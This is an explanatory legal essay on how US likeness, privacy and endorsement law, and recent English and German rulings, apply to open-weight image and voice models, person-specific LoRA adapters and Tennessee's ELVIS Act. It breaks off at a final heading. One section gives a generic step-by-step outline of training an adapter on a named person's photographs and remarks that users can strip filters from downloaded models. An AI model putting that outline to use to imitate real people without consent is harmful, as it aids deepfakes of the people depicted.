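# Likeness and consent law and the open release of generative model weights

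## What are likeness rights, and how does a released model imitate a person?

Likeness rights are legal rights to object when someone else uses your face, voice or name without permission. In the United States, the most important is the right of publicity, a state-law right to control certain uses of your identity, mainly commercial ones. Privacy, trademark and criminal law overlap with it.

Courts and legislatures made most of these rules with photographs, advertisements and human impersonators in mind. Since 2022, developers have released generative models (programs that produce new images, video or speech) as files that anyone can download, keep and alter. Some files in circulation imitate one named person, while others are general models that can imitate almost anyone. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024) uses the term "digital replica"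 for a video, image or audio recording that realistically but falsely depicts an individual. The term does not cover the software that produces the replica.

### The right of publicity

The name "right of publicity" comes from *Haelan Laboratories, Inc. v. Topps Chewing Gum, Inc.* (1953), a decision by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in a dispute between two chewing gum makers. Haelan had contracts giving it the exclusive right to use baseball players' photographs to sell gum. Topps used photographs of some of the same players, in some cases after persuading them to sign with Topps as well. Topps argued that Haelan had no right to enforce. It said that New York's privacy statute let a player object to the use of his picture, that Haelan's contracts merely waived that objection, and that a personal right not to have one's feelings hurt could not be transferred to a company.

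A majority of the judges disagreed. They held that, besides a right of privacy, a man has "a right in the publicity value of his photograph", which he can grant exclusively to somebody else. They remarked that many actors and ballplayers objected to exposure only when they weren't paid for it. The right was therefore commercial from the start, and the plaintiff who established it was a company holding a licence.

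Most states now recognise the right in some form. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024) cites a count of 35 states as of 2020. These laws usually let people sue over unauthorised commercial use of their identity, but states differ on which uses they forbid and who can sue. Some forbid only advertising, while others forbid any use that profits the user, such as a video-game character based on a real athlete. Some allow everyone to sue, and others only people whose identity has commercial value. Virginia lets heirs sue for 20 years after the person's death, and Tennessee lets them sue indefinitely as long as they keep exploiting the right. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), some state statutes mainly protect performers, celebrities or the dead, while others protect any identifiable individual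 from unauthorised digital replicas. There is no uniform federal law, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted when a Senate committee approved a bill to create one in June 2026.

California has both a statute and a common-law right developed by judges. Under California's *Civil Code section 3344*, a person may sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products, or to advertise or sell something, without consent. The defendant owes $750 or the actual damages, whichever is greater, plus any further profits from the use. Since January 2026, defendants have normally had two business days to comply with a court order to remove or recall the material. News, sports broadcasts and political campaigns are exempt. The common-law claim is wider. According to the *California* page of the Right of Publicity Roadmap, a guide by the law professor Jennifer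 Rothman, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity without consent and to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise", and that injury resulted. The plaintiff need not be famous, though courts disagree about whether a living plaintiff's identity must have had commercial value before the use.

Two California cases involving singers established that the right can cover an imitation as well as an original. In 1985 Ford's advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, wanted the original performers to sing popular 1970s songs in its television commercials. Bette Midler's manager refused. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years, played her Midler's recording of "Do You Want To Dance" and told her to sound as much like it as possible. Several of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler. The agency had a licence for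 the song and did not use Midler's name or picture.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, allowed Bette Midler to go to trial over a commercial that imitated her voice, but only under the common law. The court reasoned that section 3344 of the California Civil Code did not apply because the voice in the commercial belonged to another singer, Ula Hedwig, and "likeness" in the statute meant a visual image. Copyright law did not help Midler either, since it permits the imitation of a recorded performance and does not protect a voice as such. The court held that sellers commit a tort, a civil wrong, if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product, but it expressly declined to condemn every imitation of a voice in advertising. A cloned voice in an advertisement need not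 contain any of the singer's own recordings, so a defendant could cite *Midler* to argue that section 3344 does not apply. That argument would not defeat the common-law claim, which is based on imitation.

Tom Waits had a stronger case on the facts. He refused to do any commercials and said so in interviews. In 1988 an ad agency working for Frito-Lay hired a musician who had spent ten years perfecting a Waits imitation, and broadcast his Doritos commercial on more than 250 radio stations. The agency's staff had warned that the commercial sounded too much like Waits. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), the Ninth Circuit upheld $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages for voice misappropriation.

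The case also distinguished a singer's voice from his style. Frito-Lay's side admitted copying Waits's style but denied copying his voice. The trial judge had told the jury that reminding listeners of Waits was not enough, and that people familiar with his voice had to believe he was singing. Under that test, a model's output does not infringe the right recognized in *Midler* if it is just gravelly blues, but a convincing imitation of Waits's voice for a commercial is what the tort covers. The test offers little protection to people whose voices are not widely known.

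### Privacy, false endorsement and criminal impersonation

The right of privacy is older. Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for it in an 1890 article, and it developed into several torts. The U.S. Copyright Office regards two of them, appropriation and false light, as relevant to digital replicas. Appropriation is taking somebody's identity for one's own use or benefit. In most states that recognise it, any member of the public can sue, although several states require a commercial purpose and some require that the plaintiff's name or likeness have value of its own. False light is publicity that gives a false impression of a person, where a reasonable person would find this highly offensive and the publisher knew of the falsity or recklessly disregarded it. The Office thought false light well suited to deepfake pornography, but much less so to depictions that are merely untrue. Some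 states, including New York, Texas and Florida, do not recognise false light. Privacy claims belong to the individual and normally end at death.

Outside the United States, lawyers in many countries speak of personality rights, which protect a person's image as part of their dignity, whatever its market value. In Germany, for example, a 1907 statute forbids distributing or publicly displaying a portrait without the consent of the person shown, with exceptions such as news.

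False endorsement is a federal claim under trademark law. Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act (*Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 1125*) forbids the use in commerce of any name, symbol or misleading representation that is likely to confuse people about whether another person is connected with, sponsors or approves of goods or services. The text lets anyone sue who believes the act is likely to damage them, but courts have been stricter. In Waits's case, the Ninth Circuit required an economic interest in one's identity akin to a trademark holder's. A celebrity has that interest even if, like Waits, he refuses to endorse anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts accept only plaintiffs whom the public would recognise. Because the claim also depends on confusion, a label reading "this is not really her" might defeat it, but an unauthorised commercial use can still violate the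 right of publicity.

In criminal cases a prosecutor, rather than the person imitated, brings the case, and the offence generally depends on what the impersonator intended. Section 528.5 of California's Penal Code, a typical example, makes it a crime to knowingly and credibly impersonate a real person online, without consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud somebody. A victim who suffers loss may also sue. Making a picture of someone and keeping it private is not an offence of this kind. Some states have separate laws on non-consensual intimate imagery, and by early 2024 Georgia and Virginia had made sexually explicit deepfakes a crime.

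### Weights, adapters and cloning from a sample

A trained model consists mainly of weights, a large file of numbers. Program code combines these numbers with the user's request in a long series of multiplications and additions to produce an image or a sound. The developer finds the numbers by training the model with software that produces outputs for many examples, measures how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The developer of an open-weight model lets the public download the file of weights. Anyone who has that file and the code can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

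Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied two families of general-purpose, open-weight image models: Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, and Flux, released in August 2024. The two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion together drew 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Developers train such models on enormous collections of captioned pictures, mostly from the internet, so a model can often produce a rough likeness of a very famous person from the name alone. It cannot do this for most other people, so users who want a likeness of them turn to an adapter.

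An adapter is a small add-on file that changes what a general-purpose model produces. The usual way to make one is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of the model multiplies its input *x* by a grid of numbers, the matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* frozen and trains only two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, which it adds so that the layer computes *Wx* + *BAx*. If *W* has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds nine million numbers. If *A* and *B* are 16 numbers wide on their narrow side, they hold 96,000 between them, about 1% as many. Training so few numbers takes less memory, so a good home computer can do it. An adapter produces nothing by itself, because it is only a correction to a particular general-purpose model.

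To make an adapter for one person, a user proceeds roughly as follows.

1. The user collects photographs. Guidance on Civitai, another model-sharing site, suggests 20 to 30 for Flux, though uploaders of some popular adapters report using about 200.
2. The user writes a short caption for each photograph, commonly with an invented word that stands for the person.
3. The training program adds random noise to one of the photographs. Guided by the caption, the model with the blank adapter attached then computes an estimate of what the noise has hidden.
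4. The program compares the estimate with the real photograph and changes the numbers in *A* and *B* slightly, so that the next estimate will be closer.
5. The program repeats this many times over all the photographs, until captions containing the invented word reliably yield that person's face.
6. The program saves *A* and *B* as a file. Anyone who loads it alongside the general-purpose model can then type the invented word and get new pictures of the person, in clothes and places that no camera recorded.

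Hawkins and colleagues cite a video tutorial in which all this is advertised as taking as little as 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. That is an advertiser's figure, and the researchers generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons. The number of uploads still supports the claim that the work is easy. Civitai had more than 34,000 models tagged "Celebrity", and uploaders had labelled 80% of them as LoRA. One of the people tagged as a celebrity had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

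Reference-based cloning needs no such training. A developer trains a speech model on recordings of many speakers so that it can produce speech in the voice of any sample. A user later gives the program a text and a recording, often only seconds long, of the person to be imitated. The program converts the recording into a list of numbers that captures the voice's pitch, timbre and accent, and the model generates speech from the text in a voice that matches those numbers. Comparable tools work from a single photograph of a face. Imitating a person does not change the weights, so the same weights are used for every person imitated.

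A ban on person-specific models could therefore cover an adapter file, but a cloned voice involves no equivalent file to ban. The speech model is general, and the recording may be an interview that the person gave willingly and that anyone can find online. Some programs can save the list of numbers for reuse, but deleting it would achieve little because another user could recreate it from the same interview in moments.

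### The singer, the hobbyist and the stranger

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a general-purpose image model. A hobbyist trains an adapter on thirty photographs of a well-known singer who lives in California, and uploads it to a model-sharing site. A stranger downloads the model and the adapter, makes a picture at home of the singer holding a bottle of diet pills, and posts it as an advertisement. The stranger could also imitate her voice with an open-weight speech model and a clip from one of her interviews. The singer agreed to none of this. The law might apply to any of the six acts that led to the advertisement.

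| Act | Who does it | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, then the hobbyist | A general-purpose model; an adapter aimed at the singer |
| Publishing the general model | The developer | Copies of the weights on many private computers |
| Uploading the adapter | The hobbyist | A public offer of a file that imitates her |
| Hosting | The model-sharing site | Continued downloads of the adapter |
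| Generating | The stranger | A fake picture that nobody else has seen |
| Distributing the output | The stranger | An advertisement that the public sees |

The last act is the easiest for the singer to challenge. The law of the state where a person lives often governs the right of publicity, so she could rely on section 3344 and California's common law. She could also claim false endorsement, since the advertisement implies that she recommends the pills. Similarly, in 2023 a company selling a dental plan used an AI-generated Tom Hanks without his permission. Rothman told the U.S. Copyright Office that such a case would be a straightforward right-of-publicity suit if the court had jurisdiction.

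The stranger may be hard to find, so the singer has good reason to look at the people further back in the chain. The hobbyist chose her specifically. The site may have known nothing about the adapter until she complained, and the developer may never have heard of her, which weakens a claim under a statute that requires a knowing use. Even when it proposed a new federal law, the Copyright Office recommended that liability begin when someone distributes a replica or makes it available, not with its creation alone.

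The singer's chances of stopping the pictures, as opposed to winning damages, depend on where the model runs. If the stranger had used a hosted service, every request would have gone to a company's servers. The company could have refused prompts containing her name, checked each picture before delivering it, closed the stranger's account, or withdrawn the model from all users at once. Filters on prompts and pictures are imperfect, but Hawkins and colleagues report that they often make non-consensual depictions harder to create.

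A downloaded model runs on the stranger's own computer, and the stranger can delete any filter code that came with it. The model-sharing site has no more control than the developer, because it stores the adapter but plays no part in generating the picture. If the site removes the adapter, new visitors can no longer get it from that page, but the stranger's copy still works, even offline, and the stranger can share it.

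## Does publishing a model count as using someone's likeness?

The stranger who posts the diet-pill advertisement plainly uses the singer's face. It is less clear whether the hobbyist used it by uploading the adapter, or whether the developer did by publishing the general-purpose model. California enacted section 3344 in 1971, and New York's privacy statute is decades older, so neither legislature was considering a file that shows nothing until somebody runs it. Some newer statutes contain tool provisions, which forbid supplying the means of making replicas, but the traditional claim includes no such provision.

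The singer could argue that publishing the file is itself a forbidden use of her identity. That argument depends partly on whether a file of numbers can contain a person's likeness. She could also argue that whoever supplied the file shares responsibility for the advertisement.

### The claim in California and New York

The singer has a claim under California's section 3344 only if someone knowingly used her identity without her consent, either "on or in products, merchandise, or goods" or to advertise or sell something.

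Section 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law lets people sue anyone who uses their name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice within the state for advertising or trade without written consent (Public.Law, *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 51*). Section 50 makes it a misdemeanor to do much the same to a living person (FindLaw, *Civil Rights Law*, listed as current in January 2026).

California and New York treat consent and knowledge differently. If the singer once told an interviewer that fans were welcome to clone her, a defendant might rely on the remark in California, but New York requires written consent. A developer who has never heard of the singer can use that ignorance as a defence in California. In New York, a plaintiff can obtain an injunction and ordinary damages without proving that the defendant acted knowingly, but must prove it to get exemplary damages, which punish the defendant.

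The title of the adapter's download page is the part that fits these statutes most easily. Both statutes list a person's name, and a hobbyist who types the singer's name into the title does so knowingly. The dispute would be about purpose. If the hobbyist charges for the download, her name helps to sell it, much as it would on an unlicensed T-shirt. If the download is free, the hobbyist can answer that the name is there only to describe what the file does. In *Lahiri v. Daily Mirror, Inc* (1937), a New York trial court defined "advertising purposes" as a solicitation for patronage. It found that a newspaper photograph unconnected with an advertisement was not used for advertising. A title that invites people to download something for free is hard to fit within that definition.

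Uploaders also post preview images to show what an adapter can do. Section 3344 defines a photograph as a photographic reproduction in which a viewer can identify the person with the naked eye. The previews are generated rather than photographed, so they fit better under "likeness", which the Ninth Circuit interpreted in *Midler* as a visual image. New York's statute lists both "picture" and "likeness". The singer should have little trouble proving that the previews show her, but she must still prove a commercial purpose. A preview resembles an ordinary advertisement if it shows her holding a real brand of soft drink or promotes a paid version of the adapter, but a row of portraits above a free download does not.

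The adapter file holds only numbers, and nothing in it looks like the singer. She could reply that her likeness is still "in" a product because the file's only function is to produce her face. She could also rely on the thirty training photographs, since anyone can recognise her in them, the hobbyist chose them for that reason, and the adapter could not exist without them. A court would then have to decide whether photographs used to make a product are "in" it when no buyer can see them there, and whether a free file is a product at all. The neighbouring words "merchandise" and "goods" suggest things for sale, though that part of the statute does not expressly require a sale.

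Her claim against the developer is weaker. The developer did not name the model after her or choose her as its subject. If she is very famous, a prompt containing her name may produce a rough likeness. But a developer who knows that a huge collection of captioned pictures must include celebrities does not obviously "knowingly use" each of them.

It would also be hard to connect her face with the developer's sales. Section 3344 deals with a similar problem in commercial media such as magazines, which do not need consent from everyone pictured merely because they carry paid advertising. Whether a use was "so directly connected" with the advertising or sponsorship as to require consent is a question of fact. When a developer sells access to its model, the connection between its revenue and any one face in the training data is slight. If the developer's launch video showed the model imitating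 the singer, she would have a much better claim based on the video than on the release of the model.

### When the release is free

A free release can still serve a commercial purpose. A hobbyist may give away one adapter to attract subscribers to a paid collection, and a developer may publish weights to attract customers to a hosted service. The singer would have to show that her identity contributed to that purpose. If the hobbyist sells nothing, takes no tips and promotes nobody's business, the New York claim should fail, and so should the part of the California claim that depends on advertising or selling. She could still make the argument about "products", with the difficulties already described.

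The singer could also sue under California's common law, which does not require the defendant's advantage to be commercial. The legal research service Alexi quotes *Ross v. Roberts* (2013), in which a California appeal court explained that the statute was meant to complement this older claim. A hobbyist who gains followers or a reputation by uploading popular adapters arguably gains an advantage, so free release does not by itself defeat the common-law claim. The singer must still prove that uploading the file used her identity and injured her, and most of the injury she could prove would come from the stranger's advertisement. She could not make this argument under New York law, which recognises no separate common-law right of publicity, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *New York Right of Publicity Law*.

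Free release also reduces what a successful plaintiff can recover. Under Section 3344, a plaintiff seeking profits has to prove only gross revenue, and the defendant must then prove any deductible expenses, but a free adapter may have no revenue. If the singer could not prove actual damages either, she might receive only the statutory $750, unless the court added punitive damages. The loser must also pay the winner's lawyers' fees, which helps a plaintiff with a strong case but makes a doubtful suit against a hobbyist risky.

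### Can a file of numbers contain a person?

The singer's argument about the adapter file would be stronger if a court accepted that the file contained her likeness. Courts in England and Germany have reached conflicting answers to a similar question in copyright law.

The English case is the High Court's *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), in which Getty, a picture agency, sued the company behind Stable Diffusion for training the model on its photographs. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. When recording the outcome in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the judge, Joanna Smith, insisted that the order state that Getty had abandoned certain claims after arguing them to the end of the trial, so that nobody could suggest she had decided them.

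The remaining copyright claim concerned importing the finished model into the United Kingdom. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that it is unlawful to import an "article" if the importer knows or has reason to believe that it is an "infringing copy". This includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the United Kingdom. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making the weights there would have infringed its copyright. Getty did not claim that the model stored its photographs.

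According to the law firm CMS, the judge accepted that a model could in principle be an "article". But she rejected Getty's copyright claim because the weights had never contained or stored a copy of its works (Adde 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim over some generated pictures that reproduced its watermarks. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", which she thought could have far-reaching effects on AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

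The ruling helps the developer of a general-purpose model more than it helps a hobbyist. Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, so the trial did not test how much such a model can memorise. It also did not involve a file that a hobbyist had trained on thirty photographs of one woman until it reliably produced her face.

A week later a Munich court, LG München I, took the opposite view in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), usually called *GEMA v. OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a named song were, and the chatbot had reproduced lyrics in recognisable form without searching the web.

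German courts treat something as a copy if it fixes a work physically and people can perceive the work from it, directly or with a device. The Munich court held that the models' parameters met this test because simple prompts produced the lyrics, which were too long and complex for the output to match them by coincidence. It rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify a separate set of data in the model that held each song. The court compared the model with an MP3 file, which discards part of a recording but is still legally a copy, and with a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. It added that a copy could exist even if perceiving it required full access to the parameters.

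OpenAI also tried to show that a model's output doesn't necessarily reveal anything about what the model has stored. It gave the model a sequence of thirteen small language tasks, the last of which asked for the German word for an electrical device with blades that moves air. Joined together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought this elaborate prompting was not comparable to GEMA's simple questions.

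An adapter resembles the situation GEMA proved, because a single invented word in the prompt is enough to produce the singer's face. Cloning her voice from an interview clip is closer to OpenAI's demonstration, because the user supplies the clip that makes the result recognisable.

The Munich judgment is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026), and the appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). German scholars disagree about the ruling. According to Förster (2026), Hofmann finds it convincing in essence, while Peukert objects that a model's parameters do not represent any particular work.

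In July 2026 the same court applied its reasoning to Suno, which runs a music-generation service. The court also held that offering the model and the application to the public was itself an infringement, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that the court ordered Suno to stop offering the model in Germany, though Suno could still appeal. This ruling matters more to developers of open-weight models, because publishing weights is also a way of offering a model. But Suno ran the service that produced the songs, so a later court could rule differently for a developer that only publishes files.

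Even if the Munich court is right about copyright, an adapter does not necessarily contain a likeness. A court can compare two sets of lyrics line by line, but a likeness has no fixed text or image, and the adapter can produce pictures of the singer that copy none of the training photographs. If it did reproduce one of those photographs, the copyright claim would normally belong to the photographer. The singer would need a judge to hold that a file contains a likeness whenever a simple prompt reliably produces one. That would be a sensible extension of the Munich reasoning, but she would still have to prove a commercial purpose where the statute requires one.

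In the OpenAI case, GEMA also argued that the chatbot had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court dismissed this claim, and MME explains that the judges did not consider the errors a serious enough interference with the writers' public and professional lives. The claim did not involve faces or voices, so its dismissal gives little indication of how a court would rule on a person-specific model.

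Data protection law comes closer to the singer's problem because it protects information about people. Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, when a model counts as anonymous. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB issues Opinion on use of personal data in AI models*, the Board replied in Opinion 28/2024 that it must be very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into the model or extract their personal data from it. datenrecht.ch quotes the Board's example of a model that cannot be considered anonymous, a generative model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic their voice. The same reasoning should apply to the singer's adapter, which the hobbyist fine-tuned on photographs of her face.

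The Board gave no single answer for general-purpose models. Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains that regulators must assess each model separately, including how likely it is that someone could extract the data. If a model does contain personal data, regulators can impose fines or temporary limits and order the erasure of unlawfully processed data, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The Board's opinion guides regulators but does not bind the courts.

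The table below applies the three approaches to likeness. None of the three bodies was deciding a likeness claim, so most entries are extrapolations.

| Approach | Adapter trained on the singer | General-purpose image model | Speech model given a clip of her |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Court: do the weights store a copy? | Open, since *Getty* involved no such file | No, on the facts of *Getty* | No, if she was not in the training data |
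| Munich court: can simple prompts bring it out? | Probably yes | Perhaps for very famous people | No, because the user supplies her voice |
| Data Protection Board: could someone identify a person or extract their data? | Almost certainly yes | Depends on the model | Not her data, if she was not in the training data |

A California court could consider any of these approaches, but they would help it decide only whether the file contains the singer. The Board's example is the most useful to her because it describes a file made to imitate one person. But section 3344 also requires her to show that someone used her identity to sell something, which data protection law does not.

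### Responsibility for what users generate

Even if publishing the file is not a use of the singer's likeness, the stranger's advertisement is, so the singer could try to hold the hobbyist or the developer responsible for the stranger's conduct. This is called secondary liability, and the best-known American rules on it for technology suppliers come from copyright law. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes three Supreme Court decisions, each a generation apart, as landmarks.

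In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because customers used its Betamax video recorder to copy television programmes. The Court held that selling the recorder did not make Sony liable, because the recorder had substantial lawful uses. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court held that companies distributing file-sharing software could be liable if they encouraged people to infringe copyright with it, even though the software had lawful uses.

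Lower courts also held suppliers liable for contributing to infringements they knew about. The Supreme Court rejected that approach on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet service provider, for continuing to serve subscribers it knew were infringing copyright. The Court held that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a plaintiff can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that its service was tailored to infringement.

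Cox had done neither, because internet access has many lawful uses and the company had not encouraged anyone to infringe. All the justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to argue that other forms of secondary liability should survive (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

If the same rule governed likeness, the developer of a general-purpose model would usually not be liable. Such a model can draw landscapes, furniture and invented people, and its developer can release it without encouraging anyone to imitate the singer. Under *Cox*, even a letter from the singer's lawyers warning that people were misusing the model would not be enough to make the developer liable.

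The hobbyist's position is harder to judge. If the download page suggested using the adapter for fake endorsements, or showed examples of them, the singer could argue that the hobbyist had encouraged the stranger. Without such evidence, she would have to argue that the adapter was tailored to violations of her rights. The adapter imitates only her, but most ways of imitating her do not violate section 3344. The hobbyist could point to lawful uses, such as a fan making a portrait to hang at home, which does not use her likeness to sell anything, or the singer using the adapter herself. A narrower right of publicity would make more uses lawful and so strengthen this defense.

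It is unclear whether courts would apply the copyright rule to publicity claims. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) notes that the Court was interpreting section 501(a) of the federal Copyright Act. State courts have the final word on what their own publicity law means. A California judge could borrow the reasoning in *Cox*, but could also apply the state's general rules on helping someone commit a tort, under which knowingly giving substantial assistance can be enough for liability.

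Section 3344 exempts the owners and employees of newspapers, broadcasters and other advertising media that carry someone else's unlawful advertisement, unless they knew that the use was unauthorised. This does not establish that knowledge alone makes a software supplier liable, and a model-sharing site may not be an advertising medium. But it suggests that a warning letter could matter more in a publicity case than in a copyright case after *Cox*.

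The German courts placed responsibility more directly on the companies behind the models. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges held the operators themselves responsible for the infringing outputs because they controlled how the chatbot produced them. Responsibility might shift to a user who deliberately provoked an output, but not to one who asked a simple question. In the Suno case, as Reed Smith explains, the company remained responsible even when someone had entered a prompt more than 100 times to get the result, because the prompts were open-ended and its model largely determined the songs.

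Part of that reasoning could apply to an open-weight developer, who also chose the training data and the model's design. But the developer does not run the stranger's copy or deliver its pictures. If the stranger also adds an adapter that the hobbyist trained, it is hard to say the developer determined whose face would appear.

### The adapter and the general-purpose model

The singer has a plausible claim against the hobbyist in California, especially if the hobbyist made money from the adapter. Her strongest evidence would be the page's title and preview images, which use her name and face. If the upload was free, she would probably have to rely on the common law and persuade a court that attention from other users was an advantage to the hobbyist. In New York, her claim would probably fail if the upload was free. Winning on the title and previews might achieve little, because the hobbyist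 could rename the page and remove the pictures while leaving the adapter available. To stop distribution of the file, she would need a court to accept that it contains her likeness or that the hobbyist is responsible for what others make with it.

She would probably lose a suit against the developer in both states. The general-purpose model may be able to produce her face, but the developer did not single her out or use her identity to promote it, and the model has many uses unrelated to her. Her case would be stronger if the developer had featured her in its advertising or encouraged users to make fake endorsements. She would then be suing over that conduct, and could win without showing that publishing the weights was unlawful.

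## Which American laws in force reach the tool as well as the output?

The singer's claim over the adapter could fail under the California and New York statutes, because a free upload may have no commercial purpose and a court may doubt that a file of numbers uses her face. A tool provision, which Tennessee has had since July 2024, avoids both problems because it makes supplying the file a wrong in itself.

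### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

In 2024, the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, overhauled a 1984 Tennessee statute. According to the Right of Publicity Roadmap's *Tennessee*, legislators passed the 1984 law mainly to guarantee that Elvis Presley's publicity rights would continue after his death, and the 2024 overhaul was meant mainly to add "voice" and deal with AI-generated replicas.

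The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *ELVIS Act (Tennessee)* (2024), creates three kinds of liability. The advertising rule resembles California's section 3344 and covers anyone who knowingly uses a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness to advertise, sell or raise funds without consent. The distribution rule covers anyone who makes a person's voice or likeness available to the public knowing that the use was unauthorised, even without a commercial purpose.

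The tool provision, section 47-25-1105(a)(3), covers anyone who "distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available an algorithm, software, tool, or other technology". It applies only if the tool's "primary purpose or function" is "the production of a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness" and the supplier knows that making the photograph, voice or likeness available was unauthorised.

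That provision does not mention advertising or profit, so the hobbyist gains no defence by giving the adapter away. A court would look at what the file is for, or what it does, so the singer would not have to prove that it contains her likeness. The court could therefore ignore the question that divided the English and German judges.

The Act also protects people whom *Midler* does not, because the speaker need not be a professional singer or widely known. It defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether real or simulated.

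The knowledge requirement is awkwardly drafted because it refers to permission for the photograph, voice or likeness, not for the tool. The hobbyist could argue that uploading an adapter makes no likeness available, so there was no missing permission to know about. But that reading would make the tool provision nearly redundant, since the distribution rule already covers people who share the likeness itself. A court would more likely ask whether the hobbyist knew that the singer had not agreed to the imitation, which a hobbyist who never asked her would find hard to deny.

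A record company with an exclusive recording contract can sue in the artist's place, and labels have more money for lawsuits than most singers. A court may triple the damages against someone who knowingly uses an unauthorised voice replica, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). Unauthorised use is also a Class A misdemeanour (Chambers, *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026).

The rights continue for ten years after a person's death regardless of use, and after that they end only if the heirs let two years pass without commercial use. Keeping an old recording on sale counts as use if the voice on it is readily identifiable, so a popular singer's heirs can keep the rights with little effort.

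Because the singer lives in California, she may be unable to use the Tennessee Act, even against a file that people in Tennessee can download. The rest of this discussion assumes she has moved to Nashville.

### Three models under the "primary purpose" test

The Act does not define "primary purpose or function". Proskauer's *The King Is Back in the Digital Era* suggests that some litigants might treat a purpose as primary if the developer explicitly advertises it, while others might insist that the technology must exclusively and intentionally facilitate a violation of the Act.

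The second reading fits the text poorly, because the provision refers to producing a person's likeness without requiring that the production be unlawful. The hobbyist's example of a fan's private portrait would therefore help much less in Tennessee than in California, since making the portrait also produces the singer's likeness. The advertising reading is stronger, but it cannot be complete, because "function" would then add nothing to "purpose".

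The adapter meets the test on any sensible reading. It exists to produce one woman's face, and the hobbyist probably says so on the download page. Deleting her name from the page would make that purpose harder to prove, but anyone could still load the file, type the invented word and see what the adapter does. The statute's list of "algorithm, software, tool, or other technology" is broad enough to include a component that produces nothing without a general-purpose model.

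Many of the celebrity models on Civitai are probably tools of this kind, though some of the people they depict may have consented, and not all of them could bring a claim in Tennessee.

The general-purpose image model does not meet the statute's test. Its primary function is to produce pictures of whatever the user describes, and the developer could not name any "particular, identifiable individual", in the statute's words, whom the model was built to depict. Proof that thousands of people had used it to imitate the singer would not obviously change this, since imitating her would still be a small part of what it does.

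A voice-cloning model is the difficult case. Its main function is to reproduce the voice in whatever sample the user supplies. Since every sample comes from a particular person, the singer could argue that the program only produces the voices of particular, identifiable people. The developer would answer that the statute refers to a person who can be identified when the tool is supplied. The knowledge requirement supports the developer, because a company that has never heard of the singer cannot know that she refused permission, and many of its users clone their own voices or those of actors who have agreed.

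The developer's answer seems the better one for the bare model, but it is weaker for anything already set up to imitate a particular person. If someone uploaded, under the singer's name, the list of numbers that a cloning program had extracted from her interview, that file would do the same job as an adapter. The Act could apply to the file without applying to the program.

Lawyers have described the provision more broadly than this. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that it "takes direct aim at AI platforms", and Chambers describes it as reaching upstream to developers and platforms. Both are right about who can be a defendant, but liability still depends on whether the tool the defendant supplied fits the words "particular, identifiable individual".

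### Suits under the Act

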